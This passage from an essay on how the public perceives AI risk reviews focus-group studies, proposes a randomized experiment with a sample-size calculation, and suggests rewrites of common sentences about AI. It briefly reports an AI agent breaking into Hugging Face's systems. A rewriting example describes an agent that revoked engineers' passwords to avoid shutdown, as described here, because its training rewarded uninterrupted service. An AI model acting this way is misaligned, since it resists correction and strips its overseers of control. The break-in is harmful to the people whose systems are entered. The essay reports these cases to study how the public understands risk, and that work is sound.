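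A more alarming example seems to have had the opposite effect. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message on AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

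Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing people something AI has done and asking what they think of severe risks. But Engagious does not say how many people took part, and there was no control group. The August script also differed in other ways, including openly acknowledging that the subject sounds like Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some may have become more worried without better understanding why an agent would break into another company's systems.

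In a July study, participants favoured all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that people may support precautions without believing in catastrophe.

### An experiment that would test the whole chain

None of these experiments measured both what people thought AI could do now and how they judged the risk of severe harm:

| Study | What people received | What the researchers measured |
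|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Articles with different wording and subjects | Views on control, jobs, safety testing and society |
| Chen and colleagues | Videos about language models | Beliefs about mental capacities, and reliance on answers |
| AI Impacts | Short arguments for AI risk | Estimated probability of catastrophe |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | A talk and discussion | Estimated probability of catastrophe |
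| Trippenbach and colleagues | Campaign messages | Which messages would prompt action |
| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT for work tasks | Views on threats, benefits and regulation |
| Engagious | Warnings, then a real incident | Reactions to messages about risk and regulation |

A better experiment would change people's beliefs about AI's abilities, check that they had changed, and then see how well people could follow an explanation of the risk. Researchers could assign people at random to one of four introductions:

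- an article arguing that AI only predicts words and cannot reason
- an article about how AI systems work, including things they can and can't do
- a recording of an agent finding and fixing a fault in a program, along with one of its failures
- an article about something else, such as bridges

Everyone would then predict whether a current AI system could do each of a dozen tasks, and say what they expect AI to do in ten years and whether they believe it feels anything. An accurate introduction should improve the predictions without making people more certain about whether AI has feelings.

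Next, half of each group would read an explanation of the power-grid case, and the other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would then consider a new case, such as an agent that runs a parcel depot, and write down what could go wrong and which safeguards would help. After that, they would say how likely they think severe harm is, so that understanding and worry are measured separately. Graders who didn't know what each person had read would score the written answers.

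If U is the average score for understanding, the most important result is a difference between two differences:

$$\Delta=(U_{\text{accurate, explained}}-U_{\text{accurate, not explained}})-(U_{\text{denial, explained}}-U_{\text{denial, not explained}})$$

The first bracket measures how much the explanation helps people who read the accurate article, and the second measures the same for people who read that AI cannot reason. If denying AI's abilities makes the risk harder to explain, Δ should be clearly above zero. If the denial makes people expect less of AI but Δ is close to zero, people who think little of AI's abilities can follow the explanation as well as others, and the worry about capability denial is largely mistaken.

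An experiment like this has to be big. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given Δ at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. If Δ is a fifth of σ, which researchers usually call a small effect, each group needs 784 people. Four introductions, each with and without the explanation, make eight groups and about 6,300 people. That is nearly eight times as many as Hou and colleagues had.

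A demonstration might also change people's view of the risk by frightening them. To check for this, the researchers could add a recording of an equally capable agent breaking into a test network. If both recordings improved people's predictions equally but only the break-in made severe harm seem likelier, knowledge of AI's abilities alone would not explain the change. That result would also help explain why ChatGPT reassured people in Britain while the Hugging Face story alarmed people in the focus groups.

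The researchers should repeat the questions a month later, since the effect of a single article may fade. They should also tell the people who read the denial what was wrong with it.

### Rewriting three common sentences

People who write about AI have to choose their words without waiting for such an experiment. The results from Hou and colleagues suggest that replacing every "thinks" with "processes" won't achieve much, and that it is more important to get the facts across. Here are three common sentences with possible replacements:

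| Common sentence | Replacement |
|---|---|
| AI just predicts the next word. | A chatbot writes one word or part of a word at a time. Systems that work this way have solved problems nobody had solved before, but they still make simple mistakes. |
| AI doesn't understand anything. | This chatbot usually gives correct advice about common plumbing problems, but it is less reliable when the problem is unusual. |
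| The AI didn't want to be shut down. | The agent revoked the engineers' passwords before they could shut it down. Its training had rewarded it for uninterrupted service, and a shutdown would have lowered its score. |

The first replacement keeps the true part of the slogan but drops "just", the word that turns a description of how a chatbot writes into a claim about what it can't do. It starts with "a chatbot" because many AI programs don't produce words. It mentions mistakes because a reader who hears only about successes may trust the next answer too much.

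In the second, a claim about "anything" becomes a claim about one system and one kind of task, which a reader can check. The plumbing example is invented, and a writer would need test results to make such a claim about a real product. The sentence leaves out felt experience because plumbing advice isn't evidence for or against it. An article about consciousness can say separately that nobody knows whether the chatbot feels anything.

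The third replaces a desire with an action and the reason for it. Writers should give the reason only if they have evidence for it. Otherwise, they should say that nobody knows why the agent did it. Avoiding "want" seems sensible, since people who watched the video about companions with intentions also rated AI higher on emotional capacities.

By Hou and colleagues' standard, "the agent revoked the engineers' passwords" is still human-like because the agent performs the action. Their neutral versions often describe AI as a tool people use for a task. That description fits a chatbot that drafts a letter, but it would be false here because nobody used the agent to lock out the engineers.
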